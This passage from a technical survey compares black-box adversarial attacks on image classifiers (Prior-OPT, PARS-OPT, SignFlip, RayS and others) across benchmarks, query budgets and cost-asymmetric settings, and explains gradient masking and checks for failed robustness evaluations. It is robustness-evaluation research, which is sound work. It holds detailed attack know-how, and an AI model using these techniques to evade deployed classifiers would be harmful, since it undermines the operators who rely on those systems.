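In the linear example, with θ = (−1, 0), λ₀ is 5/3. The gradient of the lead with respect to θ is (0, 6.67), and the lead falls by 3 per unit of distance. Dividing the gradient by 3 gives (0, 2.22), the true gradient of the ray distance. Prior-OPT needs only the direction of this gradient, which it finds without querying the target.

Targeted attacks are harder to guide because the ray may never reach the target class on the substitute model. When that happens, Prior-OPT uses another wrong class that the ray does reach, so its guess may be about a different boundary from the target class's.

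### Combining the guess with random probes

With one substitute and 200 directions in total, Prior-OPT combines them as follows:

1. Draw 199 random directions. From each, remove the part that lies along the guess or along an earlier random direction. For example, if the guess is (0, 1), the random direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0), which the attack rescales to (1, 0).
2. Test each random direction with one query, as Sign-OPT does, and add them up by sign into a single direction v.
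3. Measure the slope of the target's ray distance along the guess and along v, using bisection. Multiply each direction by its slope and add the two.

The first step keeps the attack from counting the same information twice. The last step lets it give a good guess a large weight and a useless one almost none. If the guess points the wrong way, its slope has the opposite sign, which corrects the error.

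A simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, skips the last step and gives the guess the same weight as each random direction. If α is the cosine between the guess and the true gradient, Prior-OPT's average squared cosine is

α² + (1 − α²) · (2(q − 2)/π + 1) / (d − 1).

The table applies Ma and colleagues' formulas to ImageNet with 200 directions.

| Cosine of the guess | Sign-OPT, no guess | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
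|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.501 |

In theory, a guess helps Prior-OPT if its cosine exceeds about 0.002, roughly that of one random direction. But this calculation counts directions rather than queries, and measuring each slope requires a bisection. Query counts leave out the computation on the substitute model. In one test on a ResNet-101, 10,000 queries took 112 seconds per image with Sign-OPT and 342 seconds with Prior-OPT.

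### When the substitute doesn't match

Ma and colleagues attacked ImageNet models using two substitutes, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ConViT (a vision transformer with some convolutional features). The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries, with Sign-OPT in the first column and Prior-OPT in the others.

| Target | No substitute | ResNet-50 | ConViT | Both |
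|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 2.16 | – | – |
| ViT | 4.57 | 5.20 | 3.75 | 3.61 |
| GC ViT | 7.19 | 6.07 | 4.45 | 3.70 |
| Swin | 9.90 | 9.63 | 5.56 | 4.90 |

Using ResNet-50 as the substitute more than halved the distance on a closely related model, barely helped on Swin and made the result worse on ViT. On ViT it had helped at 2,000 queries (22.7, against 25.3 without it), but the advantage was gone by 5,000. This doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns only the accuracy of a single estimate. The substitute's guess may have led the search towards a poor local minimum, and the bisections also used up queries.

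Random probes keep the attack progressing when the substitute's gradient is a poor guide. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, a version of Prior-OPT that used only ResNet-50's gradient stalled at a distance of about 53. Sign-OPT, which uses no substitute, reduced the distance from 53.0 at 1,000 queries to 13.2 at 20,000. The full Prior-OPT, which adds random probes, reached 12.9, so by then the substitute gave almost no advantage.

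When queries are few, much of a substitute model's benefit can come from the starting direction it provides. Ma and colleagues ran PGD on ResNet-50 and used the result to start attacks on ResNet-101. After 1,000 queries, this start had cut Prior-OPT's mean distance from 18.4 to 4.9 and SQBA's from 8.9 to 6.9. By 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT's result was almost the same with or without the PGD start.

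Using more substitutes usually helps, especially if one of them is closer to the target. Going from one substitute to five cut the distance on Swin from 9.63 to 2.58, but the single substitute was ResNet-50, while four of the five were vision transformers or close relatives. Five substitutes trained on ImageNet also cut the distance on CLIP from 35.7 to 5.7, even though CLIP's training data and method are very different. However, Ma and colleagues used only images that CLIP and all five substitutes classified correctly, which may have favoured images on which the models behave alike.

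### PARS-OPT: adding guesses to accelerated search

PARS-OPT, from Xu and colleagues, adds gradients from substitute models to ARS-OPT, which estimates the slope at a lookahead direction and builds up momentum. PARS-OPT gets a guess from each substitute model in the same way as Prior-OPT. It then makes these guesses perpendicular to one another and to the random directions, and measures the slope along each guess and along the combined random direction v.

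ARS-OPT scales up the estimate it uses for the momentum, because random probes make that estimate too short. PARS-OPT scales up only the part along v. The part along a guess needs no correction, because the attack has measured the slope there directly.

PARS-OPT also estimates the share of the squared gradient that lies along the guesses, and uses it to set the size of the momentum update and the lookahead. According to the convergence bound, one iteration on ImageNet with a guess whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1 is worth about 3.6 iterations without the guess. Like ARS-OPT's bound, this one assumes that the ray distance is convex.

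Xu and colleagues tested substitutes and a 9,408-dimensional subspace separately and together. These are mean ℓ2 distances on Inception-v4, which takes images with 268,203 coordinates:

| Additions to ARS-OPT | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 12.69 |
| Subspace | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 7.38 |
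| One substitute | 14.02 | 3.82 | 49.37 | 13.67 |
| Two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 12.32 |
| Subspace and one substitute | 19.55 | 3.54 | 55.18 | 7.84 |
| Subspace and two substitutes | 20.52 | 3.45 | 55.28 | 8.33 |

In untargeted attacks, using one substitute model helped about as much as searching the subspace by 10,000 queries, and much more at 2,000. In long targeted attacks, nearly all the gain came from the subspace, and adding substitutes to it made the result slightly worse. The gains from the two methods are not simply additive, since untargeted attacks with two substitutes did better in the full space than in the subspace.

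Acceleration itself mattered most in targeted attacks. With the same single substitute model, PARS-OPT reached 13.67 after 20,000 queries, while Prior-OPT reached 19.80. In untargeted attacks, the two were close after 10,000 queries, at 3.82 and 4.03.

### What each addition assumes

Attacks that search over upscaled noise or low frequencies need no other model, but they do need data in which neighbouring coordinates behave alike. Attacks that search over learned components also need reference models and a large set of similar images, though Li and colleagues point out that the reference models can be trained on different data from the target.

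A substitute requires more, because it has to perform a similar task on similar data, and the results above suggest that it should also have a related architecture. For adversarially trained targets, Ma and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used adversarially trained substitutes, which are the natural choice. Good substitutes are easy to find for ImageNet, where many trained networks are public, but there may be none for a classifier trained on private medical scans.

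A ranking that mixes attacks with and without these additions therefore depends on what the testers had available as well as how well the attacks search. In Xu and colleagues' targeted tests on Inception-v4, QEBA, which uses a subspace, reached a perturbation size of 9.25 after 20,000 queries. ARS-OPT reached 12.69 without a subspace and 7.38 with one, so QEBA's lead over plain ARS-OPT doesn't show that it has the better search method.

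Biased Boundary Attack has the opposite problem in these comparisons, because Ma and colleagues ran it with the substitute but without smooth noise or the mask, the two biases that had helped it most in Brunner and colleagues' tests.

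## Comparing black-box attacks at equal cost

A tester can give every black-box attack the same number of queries and compare the sizes of the perturbations, or fix a perturbation radius and compare how many images each attack succeeds on and how many queries it uses. The two methods can rank the same attacks differently, and the ranking also depends on the query limit, the radius and the target model.

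### BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues built BlackboxBench to test attacks under the same rules. It covers 59 attacks from 2017 to 2023: 16 score-based, 13 label-only, and 30 transfer attacks, which make adversarial examples on a substitute model without querying the target. Attacks of the same kind share most of their code and differ only in the steps that define them.

The tests of score-based and label-only attacks used six CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, five of them adversarially trained. Most attacks ran in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with and without a target class. On ImageNet, an attack succeeded if it found an adversarial example within a distance of 3 in ℓ2 or 0.03 in ℓ∞, using at most 10,000 queries if untargeted or 100,000 if targeted.

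On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, the best score-based attack was MCG, with PRGF close behind. Both use substitute models. Among score-based attacks without a substitute, Square Attack was the best random-search method and SignHunter was the best gradient-estimation method. Among label-only attacks, CISA, which also uses a substitute, had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries in all four combinations of norm and goal. RayS was the best label-only attack that used random search.

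When Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, the rankings stayed the same and the averages hardly moved. But the team ran many attacks in a norm they weren't designed for, which probably hurt Sign-OPT in ℓ∞ and RayS in ℓ2. The benchmark also leaves out SurFree and CGBA.

Its ranking of individual attacks is more useful than its comparison of categories. It counts GeoDA as random search, though GeoDA estimates the normal to the decision boundary, and counts Triangle Attack as gradient estimation, though Triangle Attack does not estimate it.

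The radius affects how much the attacks' success rates differ. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and all the others on 100%, so only query counts can distinguish the others at that radius.

### What makes an image expensive to attack

Some images took thousands of queries with every attack, and on others every attack failed. Zheng and colleagues mapped the predicted classes around easy and hard images and found that the easy ones lay close to boundaries between several classes, while the hard ones lay far from any boundary.

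This explanation is plausible, but the maps are weak evidence for it. Each one shows a flat slice through a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the boundary may be much closer in a direction outside the slice. The hard group also mixes two kinds of image. Some have no adversarial example within the permitted radius, so more queries can't help, while others have one that the attack missed. A strong gradient attack can often tell these cases apart, because any adversarial example it finds within the radius shows that the black-box attack missed one.

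The cost of an attack also depends on the target model. Zheng and colleagues measured how hard each model was to attack by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. For most attacks, ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 were harder targets than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3 was sometimes as hard as the two newer networks, for instance against Sign-OPT and Bandits.

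This ratio understates the difficulty of robust models because it averages queries only over successful attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds on half the images against model A, with an average of 1,000 queries, and on all the images against model B, with an average of 2,000. The ratio is 2,000 for both models. But with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the attack also uses 10,000 on every failure, so each success against model A takes 11,000 queries on average.

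Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet images to widths between 32 and 400 pixels and found that attacks at the same ℓ∞ radius succeeded less often on smaller images. Based on the distance formula for linear scores, this may be because a smaller image has fewer slopes to add up, which tends to increase the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary. The boundary's normal is easier to estimate for a smaller image, but that can't help if the boundary lies outside the radius.

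### Label-only attacks from 2,000 to 20,000 queries

Xu and colleagues instead compared distances, running their own attacks, ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT, and 13 earlier methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. They attacked Inception-v4, which takes images 299 pixels wide, and a Swin transformer, which takes images 224 pixels wide. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for nine of the attacks, run without a target class.

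| Attack | Additional help | Inception-v4: 2,000 queries | 4,000 | 10,000 | Swin: 2,000 queries | 4,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDA | None listed | 20.12 | 14.33 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 28.03 | 19.12 |
| SurFree | None | 38.48 | 26.35 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 23.58 | 13.06 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | None | 44.53 | 26.31 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 27.32 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | None | 48.23 | 23.27 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 26.41 | 9.90 |
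| ARS-OPT | None | 46.60 | 24.24 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 20.04 | 7.21 |
| QEBA | Subspace | 16.54 | 8.08 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 16.99 | 7.02 |
| CGBA-H | Subspace | 15.12 | 7.83 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 17.01 | 7.81 |
| SQBA | One substitute | 19.03 | 12.80 | 7.42 | 20.40 | 13.40 | 7.56 |
| PARS-OPT | One substitute | 14.02 | 6.31 | 3.82 | 29.26 | 12.77 | 5.01 |

Changing the number of queries can reverse the ranking of attacks. Among the first five attacks, Sign-OPT was last on Inception-v4 at 2,000 queries and first at 10,000, while SurFree fell from second place to last. A ranking made at one of these budgets therefore shouldn't be used to choose an attack at the other.

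The model matters as much. On Inception-v4 at 2,000 queries, GeoDA's mean distance was less than half of HopSkipJumpAttack's. On Swin it was only about a fifth shorter, and by 4,000 queries GeoDA was the worst of the nine attacks. The result on a ViT was intermediate. Ma and colleagues measured distances of 12.9 for GeoDA and 19.4 for HopSkipJumpAttack at 2,000 queries, but 6.3 and 5.6 at 10,000.

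GeoDA's early lead may come partly from searching a subspace. Xu and colleagues list it as searching all coordinates, but Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, say that it uses a subspace built from waves, as CGBA does. When Rahmati and colleagues made both attacks search every coordinate of ResNet-50 images, GeoDA's lead over HopSkipJumpAttack was much smaller. Searching a subspace might also help explain the weak result on Swin, where the distances for QEBA and CGBA-H at 2,000 queries were almost twice those on Inception-v4. It can't be the whole explanation, because ARS-OPT with a subspace did slightly better on Swin (23.04 against 25.02).

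QEBA is HopSkipJumpAttack with probes drawn from a subspace, which reduces the number of queries it needs. In the same table, QEBA needed between 2,000 and 4,000 queries on Inception-v4, and between 6,000 and 8,000 on Swin, to match what HopSkipJumpAttack achieved in 10,000.

SQBA's results depend least on the model. On Swin, it led every other attack in the table at 2,000 queries, but others overtook it with more queries.

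Xu and colleagues also ran targeted attacks with up to 20,000 queries. These tests don't include GeoDA and SQBA because those methods can only run untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Additional help | Inception-v4: 2,000 queries | 20,000 | Swin: 2,000 queries | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | None | 74.89 | 23.15 | 61.31 | 18.73 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | None | 79.00 | 19.52 | 50.96 | 12.75 |
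| Sign-OPT | None | 65.20 | 16.28 | 44.91 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | None | 65.53 | 12.69 | 38.85 | 6.96 |
| QEBA | Subspace | 58.31 | 9.25 | 42.99 | 8.91 |
| CGBA-H | Subspace | 56.32 | 11.56 | 37.81 | 10.83 |
| PARS-OPT | One substitute | 49.37 | 13.67 | 38.01 | 7.29 |

Sign-OPT beat HopSkipJumpAttack at both query limits on Inception-v4. On Swin it was ahead at first but finished far behind, possibly because it got stuck near a poor part of the decision boundary. ARS-OPT had the smallest mean perturbation of these seven attacks on Swin after 20,000 queries, even without using a subspace. On Inception-v4, both subspace attacks beat it. A version of ARS-OPT that uses a subspace had the smallest mean of all the attacks tested on both models (3.79 on Swin).

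All these figures are means, which give a lot of weight to the few images where an attack does badly. They aren't comparable with the medians most of the earlier papers report.

### What counts as a success

Xu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues also report success rates on ImageNet. They count an attack as successful if the ℓ2 distance is below

√(0.001d),

where d is the number of coordinates. At exactly this distance, the root-mean-square change per colour value is √0.001, or about 8/255, whatever the size of the image. The threshold is about 16.4 for images 299 pixels wide and 12.3 for images 224 pixels wide.

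These thresholds are generous. BlackboxBench and the robustness tests by Scionis and colleagues both use an ℓ2 radius of 3 on ImageNet, and the thresholds here are 5.5 and 4.1 times as large.

A high success rate at a distance threshold of 16.4 is therefore weak evidence of success at 3. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, every attack that Xu and colleagues tested had a mean distance below 16.4. None had a mean below 3, though PARS-OPT with two substitutes came close, at 3.05. Most of these attacks probably succeed on a large majority of images at 16.4, but many would often fail at 3.

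Changing the threshold can also change which attack has the higher success rate. Suppose one attack finds distances of 2, 2, 20 and 20 on four images, and another finds 5 on all of them. At a threshold of 16.4, the first succeeds on half the images and the second on all of them. At a threshold of 3, the first still succeeds on half, but the second succeeds on none. Publishing the full list of distances, or a curve of success rate against threshold, would let readers apply their own threshold.

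Xu and colleagues report both measures for attacks on CLIP. The attacks were untargeted and used ResNet-50 and ConViT as substitutes.

| Attack | Substitutes | Mean distance: 2,000 queries | 10,000 | Success rate: 2,000 queries | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | None | 49.44 | 35.71 | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| ARS-OPT | None | 47.42 | 24.02 | 16.2% | 30.7% |
| Prior-OPT | Two | 18.09 | 10.43 | 50.1% | 73.4% |
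| PARS-OPT | Two | 18.67 | 8.38 | 48.7% | 78.8% |

Prior-OPT was slightly ahead at 2,000 queries, and PARS-OPT was clearly ahead at 10,000. At 4,000 queries, PARS-OPT had the smaller mean distance (12.25 against 12.66), but Prior-OPT had the higher success rate (65.6% against 65.1%).

### Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

Most of the results so far come from models with no defence. Ma and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also tested adversarially trained ImageNet models, and each group's own attacks did best. Neither paper included a gradient attack, so the distances they report don't show how close the label-only attacks came to the smallest perturbation.

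Success rates at a fixed radius do allow that comparison. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, attacked robust ImageNet models from RobustBench at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, using 5,000 images. The table gives success rates for AutoAttack and three black-box attacks. Square Attack uses scores, SignFlip uses only labels, and BASES uses scores and ten ordinary substitute models.

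| Target model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

Square Attack succeeded about a third to two-fifths as often as AutoAttack, and SignFlip at most a tenth as often. A tester who ran only SignFlip on the ResNet-50 would conclude that about 96% of images resist attack, but AutoAttack shows that at most 56% do.

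Other label-only attacks can be much stronger than SignFlip. With up to 40,000 queries per image, Chen and Gu's RayS left accuracy only a few points higher than PGD did on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. SignFlip's poor result is therefore specific to that attack and the models it was tested on, and a stronger label-only attack with more queries might narrow the gap.

The BASES column shows how much a ranking can depend on the substitutes. On an ordinary ResNet-50, BASES succeeded on 81% of images and Square Attack on 79%, but on the robust ResNet-50, BASES did far worse than Square Attack. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES adversarially trained substitutes, its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, above Square Attack's, but its success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 81% to 18%. BlackboxBench's finding that substitutes help score-based attacks thus holds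 only if the substitutes were trained similarly to the target.

More queries don't make up for a poor match between the substitute models and the target. In a separate test on the robust ResNet-50, doubling the queries raised BASES's success rate only from 13.8% to 14.1%, and that of TREMBA, another attack that uses substitutes, from 32.7% to 37.8%.

BlackboxBench reports much better results for label-only attacks. In targeted ℓ∞ attacks at a radius of 0.03, with up to 100,000 queries, RayS and SignFlip succeeded on more than 70% of images under every defence tested. QEBA succeeded on around 40%, while OPT and Sign-OPT often succeeded on none. The radius is almost twice that of Djilani and colleagues, and one of the two adversarially trained models had been trained against perturbations of only 1/255. But targeted attacks should be harder than untargeted ones, and Yuan and colleagues found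 that RayS found no usable direction in targeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet models with 10,000 queries. The difference in query limits may explain some of the disagreement, but the results are hard to reconcile.

Zheng and colleagues also found that adversarial training lowers the success rate without much changing the average number of queries per success. That average covers only the successful attacks, which are mostly on easier images, and leaves out the queries spent on the others, so it doesn't show that robust models take as few queries to attack overall.

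### A lower bound on queries

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves, for one version of the problem, a limit on how far a better attack can reduce the number of queries.

In this setting, the attacker knows how the data are distributed and how the classifier learns, and has unlimited computing power, but doesn't know the training set. The attacker submits q inputs to the two-class classifier and sees the labels it assigns. Then, without further queries, the attacker must write down a rule that perturbs every possible input by at most ε. The attack succeeds if this rule fools the classifier at least half as often as the best possible rule. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker succeed for 99% of training sets.

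The proof rests on counting. With two possible answers per query, q queries have at most 2^q different outcomes, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that any single rule works against at most a share p of the classifiers that training might produce. Then 2^q rules work against at most 2^q · p of them, and to succeed with probability 1 − κ the attacker needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / p).

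If each rule works for one classifier in 1,000 and the attacker must succeed 99% of the time, q is at least log₂ 990, so the attacker needs at least 10 queries. The bound is high when training can produce many decision boundaries that need different perturbations.

Głuch and Urbanke analyse a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On an artificial task with two parallel lines of points, finding nearly all the possible adversarial examples takes a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. The attacker has to explore the whole boundary because they can learn almost nothing about one part of it from another.

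A linear classifier is the opposite case. In the earlier example with the score 3a + 4b − 5, two bisections find two boundary points, which determine the whole line. The attacker can then calculate the nearest boundary point to any input without another query, no matter how many examples the classifier was trained on.

For a quadratic network that separates two concentric spheres in d dimensions, Głuch and Urbanke argue that the attacker needs at least on the order of d queries. They prove this for a simplified version of the network's errors and conjecture that it holds for the real network. They expect about d² queries to be enough, since describing the boundary, an ellipsoid, takes about that many numbers.

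Another of their theorems links the bound to accuracy. If a classifier has an error rate of δ but is vulnerable on a share η of inputs, the bound is log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. Here C is a constant such that training produces an error at any given point with probability at most C times the average error rate. With η = 0.5, C = 1 and an error rate of one in a million, the bound is 18 queries, so the theorem gives even a nearly perfect classifier only a modest guarantee.

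These results don't limit the attacks in the tables above, because HopSkipJumpAttack and the others make new queries for every image and need to fool the model only on that image. Głuch and Urbanke explicitly set that problem aside. Even the nearest-neighbour classifier could be easy to attack at a single point, because only the boundary around that point matters. The counting argument also assumes two possible answers per query, so it doesn't cover score-based attacks. Finally, a lower bound might not be reachable by any attack, so testers can't use it to work out how far current attacks are from the best possible.

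### When some queries cost more than others

Counting queries gives each one equal weight. But in some systems, one output class triggers a human review or a penalty, so queries that receive that label are much worse for the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues measured how often attacks make such queries.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) used an ImageNet ResNet-50 as a stand-in and treated queries that returned the image's original class as the expensive ones. The table gives the median number of queries each attack took to reach a median distance of 10 in ℓ2 or 8/255 in ℓ∞. The last column gives the share of queries used to measure distances to the boundary, mostly by bisection. The other queries tested single points.

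| Norm | Attack | All queries | Expensive queries | Share expensive | Used to measure distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% | 98% |
| | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% | 0% |
| | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% | 23% |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 1,752 | 953 | 54% | 7% |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJumpAttack | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% | 8% |
| | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% | 64% |

Close to half of the queries are expensive in three of the attacks. Random probes around a boundary point fall about equally on both sides, and so do bisection steps if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval. RayS has a higher share. Of its single-point tests, 67% were expensive, since a flip that fails returns the original label. Of the queries it used to measure distances, 78% were expensive, probably because a successful flip often shortens the distance only a little, so most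 of the points tested by bisection fall short of the boundary.

Counting only expensive queries changes the gaps between these attacks but not their order. OPT made 2.1 times as many queries as Boundary Attack but only 1.3 times as many expensive ones. In ℓ∞, RayS's advantage over HopSkipJumpAttack falls from a factor of 11 to 7.

The exact query counts may not carry over to other implementations. Boundary Attack reached a median of 10 in fewer than 5,000 queries here, but in Chen and colleagues' tests on the same type of network it was still at 32 after 5,000 queries.

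If an expensive query costs c times as much as an ordinary one, the total cost is

(ordinary queries) + c · (expensive queries).

With c = 10, HopSkipJumpAttack's 1,752 queries in ℓ2 cost as much as 10,329 ordinary ones. Since c differs between systems, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that papers report both counts. They also measured attacks redesigned to make fewer expensive queries. In ℓ2, the version that made the fewest reduced them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but it made 350 to 1,400 times as many ordinary queries as the original attack. They estimate that this trade is worthwhile only if c is around 1,000.

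Salmani and colleagues compared, at the same total cost, standard attacks with versions adjusted for a given c. The table gives median ℓ2 distances on one of their ImageNet models, with the standard attack first and the adjusted one second. The third column is an estimate of how many queries the standard attack can make for that cost if half of them are expensive.

| c | Total cost | Approximate queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | GeoDA | CGBA | SurFree |
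|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 6,700 | 2.24 / 2.13 | 2.80 / 2.93 | 1.21 / 1.15 | 4.09 / 3.45 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2.77 / 2.39 | 3.21 / 2.80 | 1.42 / 1.33 | 5.19 / 3.52 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 3,000 | 4.66 / 2.16 | 4.02 / 2.11 | 2.22 / 1.58 | 5.21 / 3.80 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 500 | 23.72 / 12.28 | 10.80 / 5.78 | 9.97 / 6.23 | 17.49 / 7.59 |

When c was 2, the adjustment made little difference to most of the attacks and made GeoDA slightly worse. When c was 100 or 1,000, it shortened the perturbations by 27% to 57%. The conference version, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026), reports a reduction of up to 40% in some settings, which is lower than several entries in this table.

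The ranking of the standard attacks also changes. HopSkipJumpAttack is second of the four when c is 2 and last when c is 1,000. The unequal costs probably have little direct effect on this drop. At c = 1,000 the total cost allows only about 500 queries, and HopSkipJumpAttack does poorly with that few even when they all cost the same.

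## Telling a robust classifier from a failed attack

When an attack finds no adversarial example, the model may be robust or the attack may have failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences published that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven had looked robust largely because attacks could not get useful gradients from them. Better attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

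### Gradient masking

Rounding a model's inputs can mask its gradients without making it more robust. Suppose the linear classifier from the first section rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1 before it computes 3a + 4b − 5. A tiny change to the input now usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack stays at (2, 1). But the decision boundary has hardly moved. The point (1.4, 0.1) is still "negative", and a label-only attack can find such points about as easily as before.

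Athalye and colleagues describe three causes:

- **Steps without a usable derivative**, such as rounding, or numerical errors. Their remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), leaves the forward pass alone and puts a smooth approximation of the problem step into the backward pass. In the example, treating the rounding as if it did nothing brings back the slopes (3, 4).
- **Randomness in the classifier**, which makes each gradient noisy. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws.
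- **Very long computations**, through which gradients shrink to almost nothing or explode. Changing the variables that the attack optimises can avoid this.

BPDA can itself be too weak. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) compared it with exact gradients on defences that clean up an image before classifying it. Exact gradients lowered accuracy more, reducing one defence, DISCO, to 0%. Computing exact gradients takes a lot of memory, because the clean-up may run a network many times. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) saves memory by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing the rest. Its attack left DiffPure, one of these defences, with 42.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 70.64% reported in DiffPure's original paper.

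Masking can also arise by accident. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, sometimes produces a jagged loss surface on which 10-step PGD misses adversarial examples. A developer who keeps the model version that scores best against 10-step PGD could unknowingly favor versions with this fault.

### Warning signs

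Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- One step beats many steps. The longer attack is probably stuck.
- A score-based or label-only attack beats a gradient attack, as Square Attack did on the MNIST network with masked ℓ2 gradients.
- Success stays below 100% with no limit on the radius. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 is enough to turn any image plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing there.
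- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger radius doesn't raise the success rate. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found that APGD's results on one ballot classifier did not change steadily as the radius grew.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also recommends testing an attack by doubling its number of iterations, whether or not the classifier masks its gradients. If the longer attack fools the classifier on more images, the shorter one had not converged.

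A model can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* against treating the five signs as a conclusive test, especially for defences that add noise. One reason may be that noise also defeats many black-box attacks, so the second sign never appears.

A stronger check is to plant adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every test input has a misclassified input nearby, then runs the same attack. Because these examples are known to exist, any failure to find one must come from a flaw in the attack. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), this test could have exposed 11 of 13 weak evaluations in published papers.

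### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned common faults into automatic checks:

| What the check finds | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the code returns an error | A step has no usable derivative | BPDA |
| The loss varies by at least 10% on average within 0.001 of the image | The gradient is too noisy | EOT |
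| The last point has the original label, but an earlier one didn't | The code throws away successes | Return the best point |
| The last 10 iterations supply at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | The attack stopped too soon | More iterations or another step size |
| The attack fools a substitute but not the target | The substitute leaves out part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
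| The attack fails with no limit on the radius | The loss leads to a dead end | Change the loss |

The checks suit a small budget. The noise check takes about 100 forward passes per image, and Pintor and colleagues ran it on only ten images. The third, fourth and fifth checks mostly use information the attack has already produced.

They applied the checks to defences whose original tests were known to be wrong, and used the results to repair the attacks. The table gives accuracy under attack on 100 images for each of six defences.

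| Defence | Original test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither version of APGD was reliable alone, but the better of the two came within two points of the repaired attack on four defences, though not on the two with noisy losses. For one of these, k-winners-take-all, the repaired attack averaged over 2,000 nearby points, far more than an attack with little compute can evaluate.

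An indicator can detect a fault in an attack without measuring how much the fault affects the model's reported accuracy. On six other published robust models, unlimited APGD failed on between two and ten of the ten images tested. Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable, though they did not show that a repaired attack would lower the accuracies. A model is also not proven robust when no indicator is triggered, because the indicators cover only known faults.

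### A defence that fell from 62% to 11%

"Ensemble everything everywhere" proposes a defence that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of one network. The paper tested the defence with AutoAttack. It also pointed out that large perturbations made against the defence looked like the target class, which many people take as a sign of useful gradients.

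Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the original attack by planting adversarial examples, and it passed only 60% of the tests. Plots of the loss showed sharp spikes, mostly due to the random noise. The rule for combining layers also masked gradients, so they attacked a version that averages the layers instead and tried the resulting images on the real defence. The table shows the defence's remaining accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 as they improved the attack.

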